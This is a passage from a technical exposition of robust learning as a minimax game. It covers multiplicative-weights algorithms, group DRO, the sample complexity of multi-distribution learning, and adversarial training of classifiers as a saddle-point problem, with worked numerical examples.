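4. After $T$ rounds, the output is a randomized predictor, the uniform mixture of $f_1,\dots,f_T$.

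In fictitious play, an older method, each player responds to the opponent's average past choices. The adversary would then put all the weight on the group with the highest total risk so far. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, a survey, describes the gradual update in step 3 as a soft version of this rule.

### Ten rounds of the two-group example

In the two-group example, when group B has weight $q$, the learner predicts the pooled mean $0.1 + 0.4q$. With equal weights it predicts 0.3, and B's risk exceeds A's by 0.08. A step size of 5 then multiplies the ratio of B's weight to A's by $e^{0.4} \approx 1.49$, which raises B's weight from 0.5 to 0.599. In the second round the difference in risk is 0.048, so the ratio grows by a factor of 1.27 and B's weight reaches 0.655.

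| Round | Weight of B | Prediction | Risk of A | Risk of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.0400 | 0.1200 |
| 2 | 0.599 | 0.339 | 0.0574 | 0.1058 |
| 3 | 0.655 | 0.362 | 0.0687 | 0.0990 |
| 10 | 0.744 | 0.398 | 0.0885 | 0.0905 |

The weight approaches its saddle-point value of 0.75, and the remaining distance eventually shrinks by about 30% per round. Increasing the step size speeds up convergence at first, but above about 33, each update overshoots so far that the weight never settles.

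The learner can bound how far its worst-case risk is from the minimum without knowing that minimum. Over the ten rounds, the average prediction is 0.373, which has a worst-case risk of 0.0961. The average weight on B is 0.683, and the lowest risk achievable under that weight is 0.0893. The value of the game must lie between 0.0893 and 0.0961 (it is 0.09), so the learner can stop once the two bounds are close enough. Drawing one of the ten predictions at random is slightly worse than averaging them, with a worst-case expected risk of 0.0970.

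### Why the mixture is robust

The proof has two parts, one for each player. Suppose that all risks lie between 0 and 1, and write $R_w(f)$ for the risk of $f$ under the weights $w$. For the adversary's part, let

$$\Phi_s = \sum_{i=1}^m \exp\Big(\eta \sum_{r<s} R_i(f_r)\Big),$$

which starts at $\Phi_1 = m$. The weight $w_s(i)$ is group $i$'s share of this sum, so one round changes the sum by the factor

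$$\frac{\Phi_{s+1}}{\Phi_s} = \sum_i w_s(i)\,e^{\eta R_i(f_s)} \;\le\; e^{\eta R_{w_s}(f_s) + \eta^2/8}.$$

The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on the average exponential of a quantity between 0 and 1. Multiplying the factors for all $T$ rounds gives an upper bound on $\Phi_{T+1}$. But $\Phi_{T+1}$ is also at least as large as any single group's term in the sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\eta T$ gives

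$$\max_i \frac1T\sum_{s=1}^T R_i(f_s) \;\le\; \frac1T\sum_{s=1}^T R_{w_s}(f_s) + \frac{\log m}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta}{8}.$$

The left side is the adversary's average gain per round if it had put all its weight on the best single group throughout, and the first term on the right is its actual average gain. The other two terms therefore bound the adversary's online regret per round. With $\eta = \sqrt{8\log m/T}$, they add up to $\sqrt{\log m/(2T)}$.

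For the learner's part, $f_s$ is a best response to $w_s$, so $R_{w_s}(f_s)$ is the lowest risk attainable under those weights. By definition this cannot exceed the max-min value. The left side of the inequality is the worst-case expected risk of the uniform mixture, and so

$$\text{worst-case expected risk of the mixture} \;\le\; \text{max-min value} + \sqrt{\frac{\log m}{2T}}.$$

The last term vanishes as $T$ grows, so a learner who may randomize can get arbitrarily close to the max-min value even when it commits first. Freund and Schapire used this to give a simple proof of von Neumann's theorem and a method for approximately solving a game. Their later journal article, *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), proves that a variant of the algorithm is optimal in a very strong sense.

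The bound can be very loose. With ten rounds and a step size of 5, the two error terms sum to 0.64, but the mixture's worst-case risk in the example was only 0.007 above the game's value. Much of this gap comes from the assumption that group risks may differ by as much as 1 in a single round. If the risks never differ by more than some number $B$, called the *width*, the term $\eta/8$ becomes $\eta B^2/8$. The width in the example is 0.08, which lowers the bound to 0.018.

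The guarantee bounds each group's risk averaged over the rounds, so the worst-case risk in every single round can be higher than the bound. In the earlier game with two specialists, the algorithm can alternate between them forever, because the adversary keeps raising the weight of the group on which the latest one fails. The worst-case risk is then 1 in every round, while the mixture's worst-case expected risk is 1/2. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee to a developer who keeps only the last predictor.

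### When the learner's answers are only approximate

The learner's half of the proof needs an exact best response, which no one can guarantee for a neural network. The bound of Chen and colleagues only requires training to come within a factor $\alpha$ of the lowest weighted loss. If $\tau$ is the lowest worst-case loss of any single solution, the most robust solution has a loss of at most $\tau$ under every weighting. The minimum under $w_s$ is therefore at most $\tau$, and the learner's weighted loss is at most $\alpha\tau$. The adversary's half of the proof does not change, so $\alpha$ appears only once in the final bound, however many rounds there are.

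Their error term for $T$ rounds, $\sqrt{2\log m/T}$, is twice the one derived above. They also prove a second bound, which is better when a nearly perfect robust solution exists:

$$\text{worst-case expected loss} \;\le\; \alpha(1+\eta)\,\tau + \frac{2\log m}{\eta T}.$$

With four groups, exact training and $\tau = 0.01$, the first bound requires about 6,900 rounds to guarantee a worst-case expected loss of 0.03, while the second, with $\eta = 1$, requires about 280. The step size no longer has to shrink as $T$ grows because the second bound allows a final loss of $2\tau$, which is still small when $\tau$ is very small.

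The output is a distribution over solutions because both halves of the proof concern averages over the rounds. Without convexity, the averaged parameters may not be robust, and neither may the solution from any single round. In some problems, the solutions from all rounds can be combined into one robust solution. Chen and colleagues also consider choosing $k$ people in a social network to spread a message when several models of how it spreads are plausible. Adding people never reduces the message's reach, so the union of the sets chosen in all rounds is robust, but it includes more than $k$ people.

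For neural networks, the theorem depends on a factor $\alpha$ whose value nobody knows. Chen and colleagues assume that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, achieves some $\alpha$ for every weighting, and they offer no way to check this. Their method did significantly better on corrupted images of characters than training on the average corruption or on each corruption separately. This supports the approach but doesn't establish a value for $\alpha$.

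### One gradient step per round

Training a new network in every round is expensive. The group DRO algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues instead keeps one network and improves it slightly each time. A round consists of three operations:

1. Choose a group $g$ uniformly at random and draw one example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the network's loss on the example, and rescale all the weights.
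3. Change the parameters by a gradient step on that loss, multiplied by $q_g$.

In practice, Sagawa and colleagues use small batches of examples and add momentum to the parameter updates. The training time is within 5% of that of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, because both methods spend most of their time computing the loss and its gradient. An earlier algorithm for group DRO selected the group with the highest average loss at each step, which they sometimes found unstable. They updated the group weights gradually to try to fix this, which also made a convergence proof possible.

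The gradual update can still overshoot if the weights move much faster than the predictor. In the two-group example, a gradient step of size 0.05 moves the prediction 10% of the way towards the best response. Suppose the learner starts at the ERM prediction of 0.14 with equal weights, uses exact gradients, and keeps the step size of 5 for the weights. B's risk stays well above A's while the prediction catches up, so B's weight passes 0.99 by the sixth step. The prediction then passes 0.4 and reaches about 0.48 before turning back. Averaging over many steps smooths out such swings.

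The convergence bound also applies to the average of the parameters over all $T$ steps. Suppose that the loss is convex in the parameters and lies between 0 and $B_\ell$, its gradient is no longer than $B_\nabla$, and the parameters form a convex set of vectors no longer than $B_\Theta$. The expected difference between the average's worst-case risk and the minimum is then at most

$$m\sqrt{\frac{40\,C}{T}}, \qquad \text{where } C = (B_\Theta B_\nabla)^2 + B_\ell^2\log m.$$

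The factor $m$ arises because each step reveals the loss of only one group. To estimate all $m$ group losses without bias, the analysis multiplies the observed loss by $m$ and counts the others as zero. This makes the estimates up to $m$ times as large, and the error bound grows with them. With four groups and $B_\ell$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\Theta$ all equal to 1, an error of 0.05 would take about 610,000 steps, each using a single example. The theorem does not cover the networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained, because their losses are not convex.

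By this bound, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $m^2\log m/\varepsilon^2$ examples. Any method needs at least order $m/\varepsilon^2$. Zhang, Bai and colleagues, whose method for minimax regret uses similar steps, describe three ways to get within a logarithmic factor of this lower bound. The simplest draws one example from every group in each round. Each round then uses $m$ examples, but the learner observes every group's loss and no longer has to scale any of them up, so the number of rounds falls by a factor of $m^2$. The other two draw a single example per round and update the weights with methods designed for partial information, one based on bandit algorithms and the other on clipped gradients. For 100 groups, each of the three needs about a hundredth of the examples in the original bound.

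### What the theory proves for neural networks

Without convexity, the usual guarantee is that an algorithm reaches an approximately stationary point, where neither player can improve much by a small change. Khan and Xu (2026), in *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems*, prove this under unusually weak conditions on the adversary's side. They do not require the payoff to be concave in the adversary's choice, only that the gradient is not too small whenever the adversary is far from its best response. An exponent $\theta$ between 0 and 1 measures how strict this condition is. A payoff that is linear in the weights, as in group DRO, always satisfies it with $\theta = 1$, the weakest case.

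The algorithm takes gradient steps for both players and uses variance reduction to lower the amount of data it needs. It occasionally estimates the gradient from a large batch. In between, it uses small batches to estimate only how the gradient has changed since the previous step, which is easier because most of the noise cancels.

For smooth losses with $\theta = 1$, the algorithm needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^6$ fresh examples, or $\sqrt N/\varepsilon^4$ gradient evaluations on a fixed dataset of $N$ examples. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes 64 times as many fresh examples. Khan and Xu's comparison includes two methods from 2025 that also cover losses that are concave in the weights. One has the same rate on a fixed dataset, and the other needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^8$ examples. Khan and Xu's main advance is therefore to weaken the assumptions rather than to speed up group DRO.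 For a class of losses with kinks, their algorithm needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^7$ fresh examples.

Here $\varepsilon$ measures the size of a gradient, whereas in the convex bounds it measures excess worst-case risk. A network stuck at a poor local minimum of every group's risk is perfectly stationary, but its worst-case risk may be far above the lowest possible. The theorem of Chen and colleagues limits the worst-case risk, but it assumes that training works well, and its bound applies to a mixture of models. Khan and Xu assume much less about training and return a single model, but their guarantee is only local.

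### How many examples do several distributions need?

So far the sample sizes have come from particular algorithms. In *multi-distribution learning*, the question is how many examples any algorithm needs. The learner can request examples from each of $k$ distributions and can use earlier examples to decide where to sample next. It must produce a predictor, possibly a randomized one, whose worst-case risk is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in its class. Hospitals that want to share a diagnostic model could work this way if each can label more patients on request.

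The amount of data needed depends on the size of the class, as measured by its *VC dimension* $d$, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way using two labels. Thresholds on a line that label points to their right positive have $d = 1$, because they can give a single point either label but cannot label the left of two points positive and the right one negative. Linear classifiers with $p$ inputs and an intercept have $d = p+1$. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best predictor on a single distribution, a learner needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples.

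Repeating this for every distribution takes $dk/\varepsilon^2$ examples. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023) pointed out in *Open Problem* that this many are necessary if the dataset is collected in advance. Any of the distributions might be the hard one, so each needs a full-sized sample. They conjectured that a learner who samples adaptively could succeed with about $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

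No learner can do much better than that. Any learner needs $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples even if all the distributions are the same, and about $1/\varepsilon^2$ from each distribution to measure a predictor's risk there to within $\varepsilon$. It was much less clear whether the sum of these two amounts would be enough. In each round of the repeated game, the learner trains on a single mixture, which takes about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples however many distributions the mixture contains. But the game lasts for about $\log k/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, so if every round uses new training data, the total is of order $d/\varepsilon^4$.

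A 2022 algorithm by Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao avoids this by first drawing a small sample from every distribution and reducing the class to a finite list of representative predictors. This step takes about $dk/\varepsilon$ examples. The table gives the totals for $d = 1{,}000$, $k = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Order of growth | Rough number |
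|---|---|---|
| Full sample from every distribution | $dk/\varepsilon^2$ | 40 million |
| New training data in every round | $d/\varepsilon^4 + k/\varepsilon^2$ | 160 million |
| Finite list first, then the game | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2 + dk/\varepsilon$ | 2.4 million |
| Conjectured optimum | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ | 440,000 |

One distribution alone would need about 400,000 by the same reckoning, so the other 99 would add only a tenth.

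### Two routes to the optimum

Two papers that appeared at about the same time settled the conjecture up to small factors. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (Peng, 2023) reduces the number of rounds. The adversary's online regret is proportional to the width, so a game with width $B$ needs only about $B^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Peng therefore runs the algorithm that needs $(d+k)/\varepsilon^4$ samples inside each round, but only to accuracy $\sqrt\varepsilon$. At that accuracy it needs $(d+k)/(\sqrt\varepsilon)^4 = (d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ samples, no more than the round would have used anyway. The resulting predictor's risk is at most $\sqrt\varepsilon$ above the optimum on every distribution.

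Risks far below the optimum would still keep the width large, so the algorithm raises them to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ below the optimum before it updates the weights. Raising them could break the guarantee by increasing the weighted average too much, so the algorithm first discards every predictor that does badly on some subset of the distributions with at least half the weight. The width is then about $2\sqrt\varepsilon$, and the number of rounds falls from order $1/\varepsilon^2$ to order $1/\varepsilon$. The total number of samples falls from order $(d+k)/\varepsilon^4$ to order $(d+k)/\varepsilon^3$.

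The improved algorithm can now replace the less efficient one, which reduces the width again. If the current exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ is $a$, the next one is $4 - 4/a$. The exponents are 4, 3, 8/3, 5/2, 12/5 and so on. They approach 2 but never reach it, so Peng's bound contains an extra factor of $(k/\varepsilon)^{o(1)}$, which grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of $k/\varepsilon$.

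*Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) keeps all the rounds and reuses the training data. Suppose the learner has $n_i$ examples from distribution $i$ and estimates a weighted risk by averaging the losses within each distribution and then applying the weights $w_i$. The variance of this estimate is at most $\sum_i w_i^2/n_i$. If $n_i = N w_i$, this bound equals $1/N$, the same as for $N$ examples from the mixture.

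To reuse the data, the learner needs estimates that are accurate for every predictor and every weighting that might come up. Ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponents, a class of VC dimension $d$ behaves on a finite sample like a list of roughly $e^d$ predictors, and a grid of roughly $e^k$ points approximates all the weightings. That makes about $e^{d+k}$ combinations. The probability of an error larger than $\varepsilon$ for a given combination falls roughly like $e^{-\varepsilon^2N/2}$, so $N$ has to be of order $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$. The sample size depends on $d+k$ because it grows with the logarithm of the number of combinations.

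There is a catch, because the weights change during the game. Distribution $i$ needs about $N$ times the largest weight it ever has, and the total is

$$N\sum_{i=1}^k \max_s w_s(i).$$

In the two-group example, the sum is at most 1.25, since A's largest weight is 0.5 and B's stays below 0.75. But if each of the $k$ distributions held nearly all the weight at some point, the sum would be close to $k$, and the learner would again need at least $dk/\varepsilon^2$ samples. Awasthi and colleagues had already shown that an arbitrary sequence of distributions can cause this kind of problem. A proof therefore has to use how this particular adversary changes its weights.

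The main step of the proof shows that the sum grows only like a power of a logarithm. The learner keeps lowering the risk on distributions with large weights, which slows any further increase in those weights. In the simplest case, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues show that a weight needs at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to rise from 1/8 to 1/4. At most eight distributions can have a weight of 1/8 or more at once, and the game lasts only about $\log k/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, so only about $\log k$ distributions can ever reach a weight of 1/4. Smaller weights require a more complicated version of the argument, which groups distributions whose weights rise at the same time.

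This algorithm also needs much less computation than Peng's, which has to check subsets of the distributions and whose running time can grow exponentially. It uses the class only through weighted ERM. Neither result gives a practical algorithm. With the constants that Zhang, Zhan and colleagues use in their algorithm, the example in the table would need more than 300 trillion training examples instead of 440,000. They chose the constants to make the proof work, and their result concerns how the number of examples grows with $d$, $k$ and $\varepsilon$.

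### The cost of a single predictor

Both algorithms return a randomized predictor. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues prove that the saving in examples disappears in the worst case if the learner must return one fixed member of the class. For an error $\varepsilon$ below 0.01 and $d \ge 2\log(8k)$, they construct problems in which any such learner that succeeds with probability above 3/4 needs at least $dk/(240{,}000\,\varepsilon^2)$ examples on average. The constant is tiny, but the bound grows at the same rate as the number of examples needed when the dataset is collected in advance. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 100$, $dk$ is about 91 times $d+k$.

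A simple case suggests why randomization saves so much data. Suppose one predictor in a large class is good everywhere, and each of the others has a moderately higher risk on exactly one of the $k$ distributions. An equal mixture of $k$ predictors, each with higher risk on a different distribution, has only $1/k$ of the extra risk on each distribution, so it is nearly optimal. A learner that must choose a single predictor has to find the one that is good everywhere, which can require testing a large part of the class on every distribution.

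Chen and colleagues' hardness result concerned computing time, but this lower bound holds even with unlimited computation. It doesn't apply to predictors outside the class, so if the loss is convex in the prediction, the learner can avoid needing the extra data by averaging the predictions of the mixture's members.

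## Adversarial examples as a saddle-point problem

The algorithms in the previous section need a finite list of distributions. An opponent who alters images can choose from infinitely many, because every image can change in its own way. An *adversarial example* is an input that an opponent has changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. In a common test for photographs, the opponent may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

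Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest permitted change, measured by some norm. The *adversarial risk* of a predictor $f$ is its expected loss after every input has moved to the worst place within that radius:

$$R^\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_0}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f,(x',y)\big)\Big].$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ this is the ordinary risk. The label $y$ stays the same, so the definition assumes that no permitted change alters the correct answer.

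### Moving examples instead of reweighting them

The maximum is inside the average here, whereas in the DRO objective it is outside. The two forms agree. Let $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon$ be the set of distributions that the adversary can reach by moving the probability at each input by at most $\varepsilon$ and leaving the labels alone. Then

$$R^\varepsilon(f) = \max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon} R_Q(f).$$

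No distribution in the set can have a risk above $R^\varepsilon(f)$, because no example's loss can exceed its maximum over the allowed positions. Moving every example to its worst allowed position gives a distribution with exactly that risk. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proves this for bounded, upper semicontinuous losses, which take the higher value wherever they jump. The proof also covers randomized predictors.

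The set $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon$ is a ball in the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which limits how far any example can move, whereas more common Wasserstein balls limit the average movement. With an average limit of 0.1, an adversary could move a tenth of the examples by a full unit and leave the rest unchanged.

Now suppose the adversary can move each of the $N$ training examples only to a finite list of candidate positions. Each example has a weight of $1/N$, which the adversary divides among its candidates. The adversarial risk is the largest weighted average of the losses at the candidates. It is again a maximum over weightings, but of an enlarged dataset, since most candidates are not in the training data.

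This adversary is weaker in one respect than those in the earlier sections, because it cannot shift weight between examples. Suppose one image has losses of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 at its three candidate positions and another has losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. The adversarial risk is the average of the largest losses, 0.9 and 0.3, which is 0.6. An adversary who could also shift all the weight to the first image would raise it to 0.9. A mislabelled photograph therefore cannot dominate the adversarial risk as it can when the adversary chooses weights up to a high cap.

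### Adversarial training

Aleksander Madry and colleagues described what became the standard defence in a paper presented in 2018. One round of *adversarial training* works as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. Attack each image with several steps of projected gradient ascent. Each step changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then brings any pixel that has left the permitted range back to its edge.
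3. Update the network with one gradient step that lowers the loss on the altered images.

By Danskin's theorem, the gradient in step 3 is correct if the attack has found the single worst position. Meunier and colleagues point out that finding it is usually NP-hard. A weak attack makes the learner minimize a number below the true adversarial risk.

The game violates most of the conditions of Sion's minimax theorem. A deep network's loss is neither convex in the parameters nor concave in the perturbation. The parameters are usually unbounded, so their set is not compact, and the 0-1 loss is discontinuous wherever the predicted label changes. Even a linear classifier with the *hinge loss*, $\max(0, 1 - y\,w^\top x)$, violates the conditions, because the loss is convex in the perturbation and the theorem requires concavity.

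The distributional form gives the adversary's side the properties a minimax theorem needs, because the risk is linear in $Q$ and, as Meunier and colleagues prove, $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon$ is convex and compact. A distribution in this set can split the probability at one input among several positions, which means the adversary can perturb each input at random. Randomizing doesn't help an adversary who has already seen the predictor, because the worst single position is just as good, but it can help one who has to commit first. The learner's side still needs convexity or randomization.

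### A game with three points

Meunier and colleagues use a small example to illustrate the value of randomizing. Half of the data have label −1 and lie at 0 on a line. The other half have label +1 and lie at −1 or 1 with equal probability. The adversary may move each point by up to 1. The learner has two classifiers, one that predicts +1 below −1/2 and one that predicts +1 above 1/2.

Each classifier misclassifies one of the two outer points, so its standard error is 1/4. Under attack, each is always wrong. Against the second classifier, the adversary moves the points at 0 to 1 and those at 1 to 0, and the classifier already gets the points at −1 wrong. If the learner tosses a fair coin to choose the classifier, the adversary can move every point labelled +1 to 0, where both classifiers are wrong. But moving a point labelled −1 can make only one classifier wrong at a time, so that attack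 fails half the time. The error under attack is therefore $\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac34$.

| Classifier | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| +1 below −1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| +1 above 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Fair coin between these two | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| +1 outside the range −1/2 to 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Always −1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An adversary that commits first also has to randomize. If it always moves the −1 points to 1, the learner chooses the first classifier and has an error of only 1/2. If it moves half of them to each side, both classifiers have an error of 3/4. This attack and the learner's fair coin form a saddle point.

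The last two rows are outside the learner's class in the original example, and the last one changes the conclusion. A classifier that always predicts −1 has an error of 1/2 whatever the adversary does. No classifier, randomized or not, can guarantee a lower error, because once the adversary has moved every +1 point to 0, the inputs contain no information about the labels. The constant classifier therefore achieves the lowest possible worst-case error without randomizing. A threshold at 3 has the same effect, since no point can move beyond 2, so the learner can achieve this error with an ordinary threshold classifier. Randomizing helps in the original example only because the learner has just two thresholds to choose from.

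### When an equilibrium exists

This result generalizes to a learner who may use any classifier. Pydi and Jog prove in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) that, for two classes and the 0-1 loss, the minimax and maximin values are equal when the inputs are vectors of real numbers and the learner may predict +1 on any measurable region. They also prove that an optimal region and attack exist. Their proof does not carry over to more general spaces, because enlarging a region by $\varepsilon$ can produce a set whose probability is undefined. Randomizing cannot help this learner, because no randomized predictor can do better than the maximin value and a fixed classifier already reaches it.

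The value of this game has a simple interpretation. If the learner knows the moved distributions, the lowest possible error is the amount of probability that the two classes share:

$$\max_{P'_-,\,P'_+}\int \min\big(dP'_-,\, dP'_+\big),$$

where $P'_-$ and $P'_+$ are the moved distributions of the two classes, each weighted by its share of the data. The adversary therefore tries to make the classes overlap. Two points with opposite labels can meet in the middle if they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. In the three-point game that distance is 1, so the value is zero for any radius below 1/2 and jumps to 1/2 at that radius. On a finite training set whose opposite labels are always more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, some classifier has zero adversarial error. A network that still makes such errors on that training set has an unsuitable class or poor training, because the attack itself does not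 make them unavoidable.

The theorem of Pydi and Jog concerns the 0-1 loss, which gradient methods cannot minimize directly. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, extend it to surrogate losses. The loss must be a nonincreasing function of the score times the label, and it must approach zero as that product goes to infinity. Cross-entropy and the exponential loss meet these conditions. The extension does not require the data to have a probability density, although their restatement of the earlier theorem does. The optimal score may have to be infinite at some inputs, as in logistic regression on separable data.

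Frank and Niles-Weed also show that every optimal attack is a worst case for every optimal predictor, and that each optimal predictor minimizes the ordinary surrogate risk on the attacked data. One attack is optimal for all the losses they consider. They suggest that this may explain *transfer attacks*, in which an altered image that fools one network also fools another with different parameters. If both networks are close to optimal, the same attack should work well against both. The argument is weaker for real networks, which may be far from optimal. The paper also leaves open how to compute the optimal attack.

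Frank and Niles-Weed also note that adversarial training keeps the network from one round to the next but computes a new attack each time, while many minimax algorithms update both players' choices together. They cite work by García Trillos and others that updates the model and the distribution of attacks at the same time. Separately, García Trillos and colleagues recast the problem as one of transporting several distributions at once, which gave them another algorithm.

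Except for the two-threshold case, all the equalities so far are for a learner who may use any measurable function. For a restricted family, such as networks of a fixed size, the theorem of Meunier and colleagues gives equality only if the learner may randomize. The theorem also requires a bounded loss, which excludes cross-entropy unless the scores are bounded. An optimal attack always exists, but the learner may have no optimal mixture, only a sequence of ever better ones.

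An optimal mixture exists if the parameters form a compact set and the loss is lower semicontinuous in them. The 0-1 loss is generally not lower semicontinuous. Meunier and colleagues count a score of exactly zero as an error, so the loss can be 0 at scores arbitrarily close to zero and 1 at zero. With finitely many classifiers, this problem doesn't arise and an exact equilibrium exists.

### Randomized defences in practice

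For a finite list of $L$ classifiers, Meunier and colleagues compute the mixture with a repeated game. In each round they find the worst attack on the current mixture, measure every classifier's risk on the attacked data, and move probability towards the classifiers with lower risk. If losses are at most $M$ and each classifier's estimated risk under the worst attack is accurate to within $\delta$, the best mixture found in $T$ rounds is within

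$$2\delta + \frac{2M\sqrt{L}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

of the optimum. With three classifiers, exact attacks and $M = 1$, an error of 0.05 takes 4,800 rounds.

Because exact attacks are usually out of reach, they also replace each example's maximum with a smooth average over $m$ random candidate positions $u_j$:

$$\alpha \log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m e^{\ell(u_j)/\alpha}\Big).$$

The adversary's weights are then proportional to $e^{\ell/\alpha}$, like the worst weights in a Kullback–Leibler ball. For the image with candidate losses of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, setting $\alpha = 0.1$ gives a value of 0.79, with over 99% of the weight on the worst position. A smaller $\alpha$ brings this value closer to the true maximum of 0.9, but the bound on the sampling error contains the factor $e^{M/\alpha}$, which is already about 22,000 when $M = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. Random candidates are also unlikely to include a good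 attack on an image with thousands of pixels.

They tested the method on a blurred version of the three-point game in two dimensions, with clusters at −3, 0 and 3 along one axis and ten random linear classifiers. Randomizing lowered the adversarial error once the radius exceeded 2. But they kept only classifiers with a standard training error below 0.4. This excluded the constant classifier, whose error would be about 0.5 at every radius. The comparison may therefore overstate the value of randomizing, for the same reason as the original example.

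Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of two to four networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They compared each mixture with a single adversarially trained network, and the attack at test time targeted the mixture as a whole. Every mixture improved accuracy under attack by more than one percentage point without reducing ordinary accuracy. Training took about four times as long for two networks and twelve times as long for four. They report the better of two runs for each setting and admit that precise conclusions are difficult because the experiments require so much computation.

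The effectiveness of a randomized defence also depends on how many times the attacker can try, but the adversarial risk counts only one attempt. In the three-point game, a single attack on a −1 point fails half the time. If the classifier tosses a new coin for each attempt, at least one of three attempts succeeds with probability 7/8.

### When alternating play fails

Adversarial training may not find an equilibrium even when one exists. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies a version in which each player makes a full best response to the other's last move. The learner fits a linear classifier with the hinge loss and a penalty on large weights. Each feature $x_i$ has mean $\mu_i$ in the positive class and $-\mu_i$ in the negative class, and the features are independent given the label. The adversary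 may move every feature by up to $\varepsilon$.

Balcan and colleagues call a feature *non-robust* if $|\mu_i| \le \varepsilon$, because the adversary can then move the class means to the other side of zero. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0.01 in the positive class and $\varepsilon = 0.02$. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the adversary moves its mean to −0.01. The learner fits the new data and switches to a negative weight. The adversary responds by moving the original mean up to 0.03, so the learner switches back. They prove that the weights never converge if the data have enough non-robust features and the penalty is strong enough.

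An equilibrium nevertheless exists, and its classifier is unique and gives non-robust features no weight. The adversary shifts each of these features by exactly $\mu_i$, which makes its mean zero in both classes, so the learner gains nothing by using it. With the weight at zero, any other shift would be equally good for the adversary, but the learner would then benefit from using the feature again. In the alternating game, the adversary always shifts features the full distance, so it never uses this attack.

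The classifier that alternating play produces can be useless under attack. In one experiment, a single robust feature agreed with the label 70% of the time, and 2,000 non-robust features were individually weak but together almost perfect. Alternating play reached 100% ordinary accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack. The researchers compared it with a method that puts the formula for the worst attack directly into the objective:

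$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;1 - y\,w^\top x + \varepsilon\|w\|_1)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2.$$

Here $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Using feature $i$ increases the average margin by $|\mu_i||w_i|$, but an attack can reduce it by $\varepsilon|w_i|$, so using a non-robust feature, with $|\mu_i| < \varepsilon$, lowers the average margin under attack. This method had 70% accuracy with and without an attack, which is the maximum possible using only the robust feature.

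The difference was also large in distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones. After ten rounds, accuracy under attack was about 20% for alternating play and 80% for the direct method. But the learner took five gradient steps per round in this experiment. With one step per round, the two methods performed about equally well, and adding a second step lowered alternating play's accuracy by ten percentage points.

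Ordinary adversarial training takes one step per round, and Danskin's theorem suggests why this works. With a new attack before every step, the learner follows the slope of the worst-case risk, which is convex in $w$ in this problem. If it takes several steps against an old attack, it starts to fit that attack instead. The result is therefore a warning against training too long on fixed adversarial examples, but it does not prove that the usual algorithm fails.

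Something similar may happen in deep networks. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) objects that existing equilibrium theory covers only simple models and players that do not change over time. It studies *robust overfitting*, in which accuracy under attack on new images peaks soon after the first reduction in the learning rate, then falls with further training. It attributes the fall to the network beginning to memorize non-robust features after the reduction. This resembles the mechanism in the linear game, but the paper leaves a theoretical analysis of deep networks to future work.

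### Do both players have the right loss?

An alternative explanation is the choice of surrogate loss. The learner should minimize classification errors and the attacker should maximize them, but in practice both use cross-entropy instead. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this is reasonable only for the learner. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, so making it small also makes the error small. But an attacker can make the upper bound large without causing any error.

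Suppose an attacker can make a ten-class classifier produce one of two outputs. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each, so the classifier is right, but the cross-entropy is 2.21. The second gives the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, so the classifier is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy chooses the first output, even though only the second is a misclassification.

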